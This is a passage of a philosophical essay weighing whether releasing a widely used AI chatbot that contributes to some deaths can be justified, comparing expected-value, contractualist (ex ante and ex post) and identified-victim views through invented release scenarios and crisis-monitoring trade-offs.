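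Fair exchange of risks depends on some people surviving. After separate deaths, a company can compensate families, regulators can demand changes, and other people still enjoy the benefits that were supposed to justify the risk. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from the mistake, and society could not act as an insurer. If some people did survive, the favourable average outcome expected beforehand would hardly console them. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, although Häggström prefers not to base his argument on them.

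Ordinary expected-value reasoning leaves little room for special caution about disasters. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do. The second has half the expected deaths, so a consequentialist who values every death equally must prefer it, but someone who wants to avoid the larger disaster may reasonably prefer the first.

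Häggström does not rely on expected deaths alone either, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. He thinks the risk is well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may dispute this, but says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

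Failures that many users share, such as a faulty update, fall between separate deaths and extinction. Adding safeguards helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. In the encyclopedia's example, three safety valves each fail once in 1,000 times, but the chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion because a single fire can destroy them all. Chatbot safeguards have the same weakness if they all depend on the same software to recognise a crisis. But a company can withdraw a faulty update within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and most users will still be alive to benefit from the correction.

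Individual consent cannot settle whether to take a risk with everyone's lives, because one refusal would rule out taking the risk, and if it were taken anyway, people who refused could not avoid it. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. A record of lives saved by chatbots would not replace that consent, because it gives almost no evidence about the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

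## Justifying a release to each person: contractualism before and after the outcome

No developer could get the consent of a billion users and 7 billion bystanders. Contractualists instead ask whether any of these people could reasonably reject a principle that allows the release. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon presents the best-known version of this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

### Scanlon's test

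Scanlon compares general principles, such as one that lets developers release systems they expect to contribute to some deaths and one that forbids it. Under each principle, people end up in different positions. One user gets fatal advice, another gets advice that saves her life, and millions save time on their email. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, not on behalf of a group or because the total benefit is too small.

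The next step is to compare the strongest objection to each principle. A person cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him immediately only by interrupting the broadcast for hundreds of millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks they must do so, however many people are watching, because no viewer loses nearly as much as Jones and we may not add the viewers' disappointments together.

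Scanlon reaches a different conclusion about building new transmission towers. Some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, yet he allows the project if the builders take adequate precautions. Fried suspects the only real difference is that, when people decide, they know Jones will suffer but don't know which workers will. A chatbot is more like the towers on the day of its release, because nobody yet knows whom it will harm.

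### One death that forbids everything, or a test that forbids too little

Scanlon originally judged principles ex post, by how people's lives turn out under them. Elizabeth Ashford objected that this would rule out many ordinary activities. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) develops her example of air travel. Some people live under flight paths but never fly, and occasionally a piece falls off an aircraft and badly injures one of them. That person loses far more than any passenger would lose by not flying, so the ex post test forbids air travel no matter how many people want it.

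The same reasoning would forbid most bridges, roads and chatbots, because somebody could veto almost any activity. Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", borrowing the phrase from John Broome.

Judging ex ante, by people's prospects, avoids the gridlock. Someone under a flight path faces only a tiny risk, and people accept tiny risks every day. But Fried thinks this gives up what makes contractualism distinctive. If people know their general situation but not their fate, each will prefer the principle with the best expected result for them. When a risk falls evenly on everybody, that principle usually also has the best total result.

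For example, suppose the system in version A saved people time but no lives. Under the cost-benefit method described earlier, releasing it would be justified once each user gained more than $1.42 worth of convenience a year, and no user would then have an ex ante objection either. A hundred people would die each year so that others could save time, which looks very much like letting Jones suffer so that viewers can watch the football.

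Fried writes that the ex ante view "proves too little" and the ex post view "proves too much". She allows for an exception when the risks are known to be uneven. An ex ante test that protects the people most at risk then differs from adding up everyone's gains and losses, and she thinks it would be an improvement. But she considers such cases uncommon, partly because people usually lack the information to act on them, and she suspects that contractualists will back down when protecting a few people becomes too burdensome. This exception may apply to chatbot developers more often than to most companies, because users tell chatbots a great deal about themselves.

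### Frick's vaccines

Johann Frick gives the fullest defence of the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Each child's outcome is independent of the others'.
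- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 known children, who have an unusual gene.

An ex post contractualist has to choose vaccine 1 over the other two, since death is worse than a paralysed leg. Most people would probably prefer vaccine 2. Frick also ranks vaccine 2 first, followed by vaccine 1 and then vaccine 3.

His argument starts with one child. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her an expected value of 8, and vaccine 2 gives her 9.99. A guardian who cared only about her would choose vaccine 2, and so would every other child's guardian. If she dies, the doctors can honestly tell her parents that they did what was best for her on the evidence they had. If they chose vaccine 3, they could not say this to the parents of the 1,000 known children.

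The usual reply is that vaccine 2 makes it practically certain that some child will die, and that this child's objection deserves full weight. Frick asks why that certainty should matter to any one child. If a girl called Clara were the only patient, took vaccine 2 and died, she would have no complaint about the choice. It is odd to think she gains a complaint because other children took the same gamble and one of them would probably have died if she had lived.

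Aaron James makes a similar argument about ambulances. Letting them ignore traffic rules exposes everyone to some risk, but each person may one day need to get to hospital quickly. James thinks this makes the practice acceptable without any need to count the deaths on each side. Scanlon has since moved to the ex ante view, crediting Frick's work.

### Breaking a policy into stages

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because some rules look good to everyone in advance but require something terrible later. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) gives the example of a rule that subjects a few randomly chosen people to painful and dangerous medical experiments without their consent. Such a rule might improve everyone's prospects, since each person is much more likely to benefit from the research than to become a subject.

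Frick answers with a test that breaks a policy into stages. Every voluntary action the policy requires must be justifiable to each person when someone performs it. The experiments fail because a doctor eventually has to operate on an unwilling patient, who by then has nothing to gain. Vaccine 2 passes because each injection is still in the child's interest when the nurse gives it.

Frances Kamm's ambulance cases, which Fried discusses, have the same structure. Kamm thinks a town may buy an ambulance that speeds if it saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But the town may not make it impossible in advance for the driver to brake for a pedestrian, even if braking would mean that five patients die. Once a pedestrian is in the ambulance's path, running the risk can no longer be in that pedestrian's interest.

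The test is particularly demanding for chatbots because the developer keeps acting after the release. It monitors conversations, decides what to do about warning signs, and updates the model. Suppose it promises never to interrupt a conversation, and nearly everyone values the privacy. That promise might improve each user's prospects on the day they sign up. If the developer's software later flags one user's messages hundreds of times, the developer has to justify to that user why it continues as before, and their prospects at sign-up are no longer enough to justify it.

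Fried finds this kind of switch arbitrary. The same woman may agree to a rule before she knows her fate and try to withdraw once she learns it, and contractualists need a reason to favor her later judgment. This challenge is fair when no one can benefit unless the group commits in advance. It is weaker when the developer can still help the flagged user without greatly burdening anyone else.

### The three versions, judged by prospects

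In version A, the release lowers every user's risk of death, so no user can object to it if the only alternative is no release. But adding the precise safeguard described earlier would lower that risk further. Every user could therefore reject a principle that lets the developer omit the safeguard, unless adding it placed a heavier burden on somebody else.

Version B fails because each vulnerable user loses far more from the release than any other user would lose without it, and the other 999 million cannot add their objections together. If the system's benefits stayed evenly spread, it would have to prevent about 50,000 deaths a year, 500 for each death it contributes to, before any other user would lose as much from forbidding it as a vulnerable user loses from its release.

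Fried treats uneven cases like this one as an exception, and here the ex ante test clearly differs from cost-benefit analysis. The test may even be too strict, since forbidding version B would mean a net 900 more deaths a year if the developer had no way to protect the vulnerable million. Frick admits that his theory goes too far when a great many lives are at stake. He treats contractualism as one source of moral reasons among several, and would let a much greater loss of life outweigh it. Rüger objects that this solution is ad hoc, and that a theory has little value of its own if other moral reasons must override it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

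The developer can usually avoid the problem by excluding or protecting the people at risk, so that nobody's prospects get worse.

Version C passes on two conditions. First, the gain must be real, so the 300 rescues cannot include anyone whom a friend, a doctor or a crisis line would have saved anyway. Second, there must be no safer way to give vulnerable users the same gain. If a change to the system kept all 300 rescues and cut the deaths in this group from 100 to 60, every vulnerable user could reject the original version.

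### Which group sets a person's prospects?

These verdicts depend on the group that the developer uses to estimate a person's risk. Suppose again that, in version C, all the deaths fall in one half of the vulnerable group and all the rescues in the other. The release lowers a vulnerable user's risk of death by 0.9 in a million if the developer estimates it from all billion users, and by 200 in a million if it uses only the vulnerable million. If the developer uses only the half in which the deaths fall, and she belongs to it, the release raises her risk by 200 in a million.

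Rahul Kumar, whom Suikkanen follows on this point, distinguishes the risks that people run as members of the general population from the additional risks they run as members of narrower groups. Narrower groups are more informative, but there is no obvious place to stop narrowing them. The person in a group of one will either die or not. If developers had to use groups that small, the ex ante test would give the same results as the ex post test and lead to the same gridlock.

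One way to stop earlier is to rely on what the decision-maker knows. Frick considers a vaccine that is useless for some children whom only a very expensive test could identify. He thinks doctors may give it to everyone, because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend to learn more about each child.

Rüger thinks Frick's view gives people too much to gain from ignorance. In his variation on vaccine 3, doctors have tested every child and found 1,000 who will not respond, but a computer failure erases the names. Frick's view forbids the vaccine while the doctors have the list and permits it once they have lost it, although the same 1,000 children would die if the vaccine were used in either case. A developer could exploit this by deleting its analysis of how users in crisis fare, or by never doing one.

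*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) proposes relying on the facts instead. Suppose a dust cloud will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, the one with a certain genetic predisposition. Steuwer argues that this person already exists and faces certain death, so their objection counts in full even though nobody knows who they are. If a truly random wheel in the sky picked the victim instead, nobody would face more than a 1 in 40 million risk beforehand, so each objection would be tiny.

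The distinction is hard to apply to chatbots. A user's history may make a certain reply dangerous, but chance partly determines whether the chatbot gives that reply. Steuwer's view still explains why losing a list of names should not improve the case for a release.

A workable rule for developers would be to take into account every difference in risk between users that they know about or could discover with reasonable effort. A developer that knows vulnerable users run a much higher risk cannot justify the release to them by citing the average risk for all users. It must change the system for them, exclude them, or give them a benefit that outweighs the risk.

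The rule also requires developers to check whether any group is worse off. They could easily test how a new model replies to users in crisis, for example, even though measuring deaths is much harder. They would still have to be careful with very small groups, because checking many of them produces false alarms. If a developer checked 200 groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about ten would seem worse off even if none were.

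### Objections to relying on prospects

Rüger also argues that the ex ante view brings back the adding up of harms across different people. In one example, a villain has locked 26 people in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass, and you must choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, the broken glass leaves each occupant slightly but permanently disfigured.

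If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say you should save her, because her death would be much worse than the disfigurement each of the others would suffer. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Rüger values full health at 10, life with the disfigurement at 9.5 and death at 0. Each prisoner then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let the person in the ordinary box die, although the only difference is that you can't see who it is.

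The number of prisoners also matters. With 20 boxes instead of 26, the same calculation gives 9.5 and 9.525, which favours saving the person in the ordinary box. Adding six prisoners therefore makes the death acceptable, although nobody's possible injury has changed. Frick accepts this, calling it "counting the numbers without aggregating". For a chatbot, this means that a fault that kills one person a year becomes easier to justify as the company gains users, unless the developer can tell who is at risk.

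An example from Sophia Reibetanz exposes a different weakness. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains a hidden mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can operate the device that would find it, but going out in the bad weather would give you pneumonia. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as your illness, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of being injured. Each one's ex ante objection is therefore a tenth as strong as yours, so you may apparently stay at home and leave the mine undetected.

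This problem is worse for software because it can have so many users. Suppose a single engineer could remove a fault that adds 1 in 10 million to each user's annual risk of death, but would have to give up a month's holiday. The repair would benefit each user far less than it would burden the engineer, so the ex ante test would permit the engineer to take the holiday. With a billion users, the fault would then kill about 100 people a year. A cost-benefit analysis would require the repair, so the ex ante test can be weaker than the method it was supposed to improve on.

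Frick could again appeal to the loss of life as a separate reason. The appeal looks unavoidable here, because fixing a fault in widely used software nearly always places a large burden on a few people and helps each user very little. Neither of these objections much weakens the case for version A, where every user gives up a tiny amount of safety and gains ten times as much.

### The same releases, judged by who dies

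An ex post contractualist starts with the people who will die because of the release. If the system only saves other users time, the release is wrong even with a billion satisfied users, because some people lose their lives and nobody else would lose more than some convenience if the system were withheld.

In all three versions, 1,000 people a year would die if the system were not released, and each of them has as much to lose as any of the 100 who die because of the release. The strongest objection to forbidding the system is therefore equal to the strongest objection to releasing it, so contractualists need a tie-breaker.

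Scanlon argues that when the objections on each side are equally strong, the number of people affected may break the tie. Endörfer applies this to ambulances, in a case where one pedestrian would die if they speed and two patients would die if they obey the traffic rules. The pedestrian and the first patient have equally strong objections. If the town still made its ambulances slow down, the second patient could complain that her life had made no difference to the decision, so the town should let the ambulances speed.

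Contractualists disagree about whether this argument really avoids adding up people's claims, since the second patient makes a difference only because the first is there too. If the argument works, it permits versions A, B and C alike, because each saves 1,000 people and leads to 100 deaths. It still requires the developer to protect or exclude the vulnerable users in version B where possible, since that saves lives overall.

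The tie also assumes that contributing to a death is no worse than failing to prevent one. Endörfer treats the pedestrian's death and the patients' deaths as equal burdens, although the ambulance kills the pedestrian and merely reaches the patients too late. If a person instead has a stronger objection to a death somebody causes than to one somebody fails to prevent, there is no tie. Each of the 100 then has a stronger objection than any of the 1,000, and the release is wrong however many people it would save.

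That would be hard to accept, since it would also forbid a vaccine that caused one death and prevented a million. To permit version A, an ex post contractualist has to treat the two kinds of death as equally objectionable, at least when the victims come from the same population and nobody could tell beforehand which group they would be in. The 100 deaths may also include missed emergencies in which users would otherwise have called an ambulance, so the two groups may not divide cleanly into deaths caused and deaths allowed.

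### Repairing the ex post view

Defenders of the ex post view have tried to make it less restrictive. Suikkanen reports that Sune Holm replies to the aviation case by pointing out that flying also saves lives and prevents other serious burdens. A ban would therefore also harm some people, perhaps including a patient whose transplant organ arrives too late. Likewise, almost any general-purpose chatbot will occasionally tell someone to call an ambulance, so there may be hardly any systems that only save time.

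But the reply covers only the parts of a product that save lives. If a developer could remove a feature and the product would still save everyone it saves now, the developer should judge that feature separately. A companion character that contributes to three deaths a year and gives everyone else only entertainment would fail the ex post test, even in an app that saves thousands of people. The developer would have to show that the feature itself prevented serious harm, for instance by preventing suicides among isolated people.

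Another repair, from Endörfer, applies the strict test only when a death is foreseeable, meaning roughly that the expected number of deaths is at least one. Under this rule, a small firm with 10,000 users may release its chatbot, but a developer with a billion users may not release the same product merely to save people time. If 100,000 small firms replaced the large one, each could release the chatbot, even though the expected total would still be 100 deaths a year.

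Steuwer shows that any rule based on guaranteed harm would be fragile. Such a rule may forbid a coin toss that is certain to harm one of two people. But if there is a tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and nobody gets hurt, the harm is no longer guaranteed and the rule no longer applies.

Rüger thinks ex post contractualists should take the probabilities into account instead, and he mentions Joe Horton's account as similar. One way to do this is to discount the objection of whoever dies by the chance that anyone dies. For the firm with 10,000 users, that chance is about 0.1% a year. With 10 million users it is about 63%, and with a billion it is practically 100%. There is no sudden threshold, and the large developer still cannot treat the death as a 1 in 10 million possibility. However, splitting the company into small firms would still weaken the objection each one faces, unless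 regulators judged them all together.

Suikkanen proposes letting people object both to what happened to them and to the risk they had to live with. When a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone, the people on the road can still object to the danger. If the driver does hit someone, that person can also object to the injury, and may combine the two objections because both belong to the same person.

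Applied to the three versions, the proposal gives these comparisons:

| Version | Objection of someone who dies because of the release | Objection of someone who would die without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death, plus a risk of 1 in 10 million | Death, plus a risk of 1 in 1 million |
| B | Death, plus a risk of 1 in 10,000 | Death, plus a risk of 1 in 1 million |
| C | Death, plus a risk of 1 in 10,000 | Death, plus a risk of 3 in 10,000 (for a vulnerable user) |

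The deaths cancel out, so the verdict depends on the risks. Versions A and C pass and version B fails, as on the ex ante view, without needing Scanlon's tie-breaker. This result is attractive because it gives weight to the dead as individuals and still counts concentrating the risk on one group as objectionable.

The proposal works less well when the harms differ. To prefer vaccine 2 over vaccine 1, Suikkanen has to say that a paralysed leg plus the certainty of getting one is worse than death plus a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. That seems to count the paralysis twice. He also lets the weight of a risk vary between versions of his theory, so some version will match whatever verdict seems right. He regards this flexibility as a strength, but it would let the developer of a time-saving chatbot choose a weight that permits its release.

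Kumar is usually counted as an ex ante contractualist, but his conditions for risky activities also help the ex post view. In his example, as Endörfer retells it, an Amish farmer called Jeb never flies but loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Kumar thinks a principle permitting aviation is justifiable even to Jeb if it requires airlines to take due care and gives anyone they injure a claim to compensation. If the compensation fully makes up for the injury, an ex post contractualist could permit flying too. Compensation cannot fully make up for a death, so Kumar's conditions do not help the ex post view with the example of the 100 people.

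The requirement of due care is more useful. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's explanation that people can reject a risk whenever a lower one would bring similar benefits. Bystanders who never use a chatbot are in Jeb's position, and they could demand that the developer make it harder for users to plan attacks, provided this did not greatly reduce the benefits to everyone else.

Kumar also allows people to object to the nature of an act, apart from its results. Endörfer's example is pointing a gun with five of its six chambers loaded at someone's legs, pulling the trigger, and then paying for the treatment. Full payment would not make this acceptable. Lonely users might have this kind of objection to a developer that deliberately made them dependent on its chatbot, even if they came to no further harm.

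### What each view would require of a developer

The views set different conditions for a release. The table assumes that the only alternative is no release.

| View | Condition for release | Versions permitted | Is saving time enough to justify evenly spread deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante (James, Frick) | Nobody's prospects get worse by more than someone else would lose without the release, and the developer can justify each later stage | A and C | Yes, if it is worth the risk to each user |
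| Kumar | As above, with due care and a claim to compensation | A and C | Yes |
| Ex post with a tie-breaker | More people would die without the release than because of it | A, B and C | No |
| Ex post, if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one | The system contributes to no foreseeable deaths | None | No |
| Suikkanen | Nobody's combined objection to the harm and the risk is stronger than the strongest objection to forbidding the release | A and C | Depends on the weight of risk |

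These views differ less about safeguards than about the release itself. All of them support adding the precise safeguard, as long as building it doesn't place a heavy burden on anyone. Most of them rule out the blunt safeguard because it prevents some deaths but gives up a larger number of rescues, which makes users less safe overall. However, someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one would have to add it.

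The views also differ in the evidence a developer needs. It can apply the tie-breaker knowing only the total numbers of deaths caused and prevented. To apply the ex ante view or Suikkanen's, it must also know how the risks differ between groups, because it cannot tell from the totals alone whether it is about to release version A or version B.

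## Whether it matters that the victims are not yet known

Suppose a government can stop a deadly outbreak in only two ways. One would kill Ruth, who lives beside the site and cannot be moved in time. The other would kill exactly one of a city's million residents, but nobody can tell which. Either way, everybody else survives. If the unknown resident's death is easier to justify than Ruth's, then releasing a general-purpose AI system is easier to justify too, because almost all of its victims are unknown at the time of release.

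Ruth would face certain death and each resident a 1 in a million risk, so Ruth seems to have a much stronger complaint than any of them. Daniels thinks the concentration of risk matters morally in itself. According to *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018), Daniels also thinks the reason to spare one person grows as the alternative spreads the risk more thinly. Stefánsson defends a similar priority in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. On his view, someone's first 10% chance of survival matters more than their last 10%, so taking a tiny chance from each of a million people is less bad than taking Ruth's only chance.

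On the other side, one person dies either way, and the resident who dies loses as much as Ruth would. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, objects that someone who dies is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living. Żuradzki adds that a surname or an identity number is not a reason to help one person rather than another. People's tendency to favour victims they can identify doesn't show that they should favour them.

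Spreading chances can even mean favouring the unknown person. In an example that Żuradzki adapts from Hare, five men will die unless a rescuer acts. The rescuer can save Anthony for certain, or save one of the other four without knowing which. Saving Anthony leaves the others no chance, while attempting the other rescue gives each of them a 25% chance. Someone who wants to share out chances fairly should therefore let Anthony die. So concentrated risk may be a reason to spare Ruth without being a reason to favour identified people in general.

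### From a known victim to a statistical one

Otsuka's *Risking Life and Limb* (2015) examines the issue through a sequence of cases in which the known person would suffer the smaller harm. As Steuwer retells them, a comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions. The government can stop it in one of two ways. Under the first, Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, would lose a leg, and under the second, 40 million Californians would be endangered. Only the danger to the Californians changes from case to case. The dust cloud and random wheel described earlier are the first two cases, and Steuwer added the last.

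| Case | What happens in California | Chance that anyone dies | Is a particular person already certain to die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition | 100% | Yes, but nobody knows who |
| Wheel | A truly random wheel picks one resident to die | 100% | No |
| Guns | Each resident separately runs a random 1 in 40 million risk of being shot | About 63% | No |
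| Gas | A gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone | 1 in 40 million | No |

The expected number of deaths is one in every case.

In Dust, it seems clear that Bob should lose his leg. But for any particular Californian, the government knows only that the risk is 1 in 40 million, which looks trivial beside a certain injury. Adding the 40 million risks together would give the right answer, but the same method would let the interests of enough football fans outweigh those of Jones, who is suffering electric shocks in Scanlon's example. Otsuka avoids adding by giving full weight to the complaint of the one person who has the predisposition.

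In Wheel, nothing identifies the victim in advance. Otsuka still thinks Bob should lose his leg, because somebody is certain to die. He discounts a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, not by the chance that a particular individual will.

In Guns, even the number of victims is uncertain. The chance of at least one death is 63%, at least two 26%, at least three 8%, and so on. These chances add up to one expected death, the same as in Wheel. Otsuka concludes that not knowing how many people will die, or who they are, does not weaken the case for preventing the greatest expected harm.

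Version A of the invented example, with 100 expected deaths, is like Guns on a larger scale. If Otsuka is right, the deaths are no easier to justify when the developer doesn't know who will die.

### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer agrees with Otsuka about Dust but not about Wheel, because he thinks a justification has to be addressed to somebody. In Dust, the president could address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", who is one particular person even if nobody knows their name. In Wheel, "the Californian who is going to die" could turn out to be any of 40 million people, so before the spin the president would be addressing no one in particular. Steuwer therefore thinks the government may use the wheel and spare Bob's leg.

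He designed Gas to expose a problem with Otsuka's kind of discounting. Since there is only a 1 in 40 million chance that anyone will die, even the worst-off Californian's complaint is trivial compared with Bob's. Gas and Wheel each have one expected death, but to treat them alike for that reason, the government would have to add up 40 million trivial complaints, which contractualists refuse to do in Jones's case.

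Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, thinks small risks of serious harm should be added together, because even a small risk of death is a risk of a serious harm. In his example, 100 Texans face certain death and 8 million New Yorkers face a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them will die. He would protect the New Yorkers, since that saves 800 people on average. A faulty update that might harm every user at once has the same structure, and on Francis's view a developer should not dismiss the risk merely because the harm will probably never happen.

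Steuwer's main reason for separating Dust from Wheel is that the victim in Dust is doomed, while the victim in Wheel is only luckless and really could have escaped. Steuwer illustrates the difference with a Second World War story that Anatol Rapoport, who first told it, could not vouch for. In the story, pilots at an air base had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have flown. Out of every 100 pilots, 50 would have died instead of 75, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been wrong even if no pilot had known which kind of plane he was in.

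Twenty-five more deaths per 100 pilots is a lot to accept in order to avoid dooming anyone. Steuwer's view has a similar drawback. In a variation of Wheel where the wheel kills ten people, he would still allow the government to use it to spare Bob's leg, though he thinks some larger number of deaths would override Bob's complaint.

Francis considers such results decisive against judging by individual prospects. In his version, the choice is between saving one known man and saving 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will select from 8 million. Steuwer would object that describing the harm of saving the one man as 800 deaths assumes what Francis needs to prove, and that the real harm is a small risk to each of 8 million people. Francis replies that both descriptions are true. His argument is stronger, because a developer with a billion users can predict roughly 100 deaths as confidently as it can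 tell any one user that they will probably be fine, and it has no good reason to consider only the low risk to each user.

Steuwer's distinction also makes the cause of a death matter. A vaccine's victims are luckless if it kills through a random mutation, but doomed if it kills people with a certain gene. Steuwer argues that even if the laws of physics determine everything in advance, not everyone who dies was doomed, because chance can be real at the level at which people make choices. He therefore counts road deaths as random and a fatal allergic reaction as closer to doom. On the day a chatbot is released, most of the deaths it will cause are probably more like road deaths, since many of the people who will die are not yet in crisis.

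### When there may be no particular victim

Hare's own argument for a limited priority is based on what would have happened otherwise. After a large vaccination campaign, there may be no fact about which people would have died without it, because that would have depended on chance events that never took place. The beneficiaries are then merely statistical, in that the campaign slightly improved many people's chances but nobody can truthfully say it saved any particular person's life.

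As Żuradzki explains, Hare combines this point with two rules. Other things being equal, we should concentrate good effects on a few people and spread bad effects over many. Suppose pure chance would pick the victim in the city. Sparing Ruth would then be very good for her and very bad for the resident who dies. Sparing the city would be very bad for Ruth and would only slightly improve the prospects of each of its million residents, since there is no fact about which of them would have died. Hare's rules therefore favour sparing Ruth.

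Otsuka denies that this makes any difference, and Żuradzki finds the distinction precise but morally arbitrary. Even Hare thinks the duty to help two statistical people is stronger than the duty to help one identified person, so his rules serve mainly to break ties.

With chatbots, the people who die are particular individuals with families. Many of the 1,000 people whom version A saves may be only statistical, because a world without the chatbot would have differed in many small ways. Anyone who considered only effects on particular people would therefore count the deaths and ignore most of the rescues.

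A developer that left out a safeguard might say of each user who died that there is no fact about whether the safeguard would have saved them. Hare describes his paper as asking whether people who don't give to charity can take comfort in a similar thought, that no person is worse off as a result. But this is a weak excuse for the developer if more users die without the safeguard than with it.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, draws a different distinction, between potential victims who certainly exist and those who may not. Suppose you must choose between two acts. In Gun, you take one shot at a person, using a revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers. In Box, you destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska argues that contractualists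 must choose Box.

The person facing the revolver occupies what Zameska calls a definite standpoint, because someone is certainly there and the act must be justifiable to them. The position inside the box is an indefinite standpoint, because it may be empty. If the box contains someone, the two people have equally strong objections, so either choice is justifiable. If the box is empty, firing the revolver endangers a real person to protect nobody. Destroying the box is therefore justifiable whether or not anyone is inside, while firing the revolver is justifiable only if someone is.

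The argument becomes much less attractive if the box has a one in six chance of containing 100 people. Destroying the box would then kill about 17 people on average, but Zameska's priority still seems to favour destroying it. Zameska replies that this is a general problem for theories that do not add up complaints. That is true but hardly a reason to follow the argument when many lives are at stake.

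The distinction gives Ruth no priority over the city, because a resident is certain to die and so there will be an actual victim. With a chatbot that has a billion users, it is also practically certain that someone will die. A firm with 10,000 users that expects one death in a thousand years may never have a victim. Zameska's argument might therefore justify giving less weight to the small firm's unknown victims, but not to a large developer's.

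### When a conversation shows who is in danger

After a release, conversations begin to show which users are in danger. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to end her life tonight. The developer may not know her name, but Daniels accepts "a very minimal form of identification", and the developer can offer her help through the open conversation.

She is still not in Ruth's position. On the earlier estimate based on Altman's and OpenAI's figures, at most about 1 in 800 users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning will die by suicide that week, compared with about 1 in 600,000 people worldwide. Her risk is therefore up to roughly 700 times the average, but she is very likely to survive. Someone who names a time, or whose messages set off hundreds of warnings, as Adam Raine's parents allege his did, is presumably in much greater danger.

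The developer's duty to her grows at this point, and would even if identified lives had no special importance. Help now does far more good, since the developer would have to contact at least 800 users with these signs to reach one who would otherwise die that week, compared with about 600,000 people chosen at random. The developer may also be the only one able to act. And under the contractualists' stage-by-stage test, it must be able to justify its next reply to her as she is now.

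A special priority for identified people would matter only if helping them meant saving fewer people overall. Suppose a team could either follow up warnings, which would prevent 50 deaths a year, or repair a fault that causes 60 deaths a year among users nobody can identify. Consequentialists would choose the repair, and Otsuka's reasoning supports the same choice. Someone who gives priority to concentrated risk might prefer to follow up the warnings, but has little reason to here, because the risk is spread across more than a million users with warning signs and nobody knows which 50 of them would die without follow-up. An employee already handling one woman's emergency should finish helping her, since that would delay the repair by only minutes.

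### Choosing not to look

If a company's duty grows with its knowledge of the victims, it may prefer not to learn about them. Żuradzki's criticism of Frick's view resembles the one Rüger made with his example of an erased list of names.

Steuwer, who relies on the facts instead, imagines a doctor with two unconscious patients who have different diseases. The doctor has to give both the same treatment, which will help one and harm the other, and she doesn't know who has which disease. Steuwer thinks the doctor would be deceiving herself if she concluded that the patients' interests coincide because each has an even chance of being helped. A developer does much the same if it treats every user as average because it has chosen not to learn which ones are in crisis.

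A lifeguard who turns his chair away from the pool is still to blame for a drowning he didn't see. A chatbot's developer cannot easily claim that noticing a user in crisis would have taken too much effort, because the chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, and checking the same message for signs of a crisis takes little extra work. This weakens the defense a developer might offer, that its chatbot is more like an unguarded pool with a clear warning sign.

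Privacy is a better reason for restraint, but it applies more to some kinds of monitoring than to others. A chatbot can recognise a crisis and change its reply without any employee reading the conversation. Users lose more privacy when the company stores warnings for months, shows their messages to staff, or contacts a parent or the police. But stored warnings can reveal a user's slow decline, so a company could reasonably let adults decide whether it keeps them. If they refuse, it still owes them good replies to what they say in each conversation.

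A company that avoids monitoring only so that there is less evidence against it in court has no such justification. Judging it by what it could have discovered with reasonable effort would remove that incentive.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms limit what a developer should do with a warning. The hypothetical detector described earlier flags about 1,800 people in a million, around 1,000 of them by mistake. If 1 in 800 people planning suicide dies that week, only one of those flagged would die. If the developer's response prevents a tenth of these deaths, the developer would have to respond to 18,000 people to prevent one death that week, and about 10,000 of them would have had no plans to kill themselves. The response might also prevent some later deaths.

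If the chatbot asks whether the user is safe, the 10,000 people who were not planning suicide each lose a few seconds. If the company sends the police instead, officers visit them at home, and a single death resulting from the 18,000 visits would offset the life saved that week.

Fear of such visits could also drive away people whom the chatbot would have helped. In version C, the system contributes to 100 deaths among vulnerable users and prevents 300. Suppose a fifth of these users leave for fear that the company will report them, and that they are typical of the group. The system then contributes to 20 fewer deaths but prevents 60 fewer. To offset the difference, the monitoring would have to prevent 40 of the 80 deaths to which the system still contributes.

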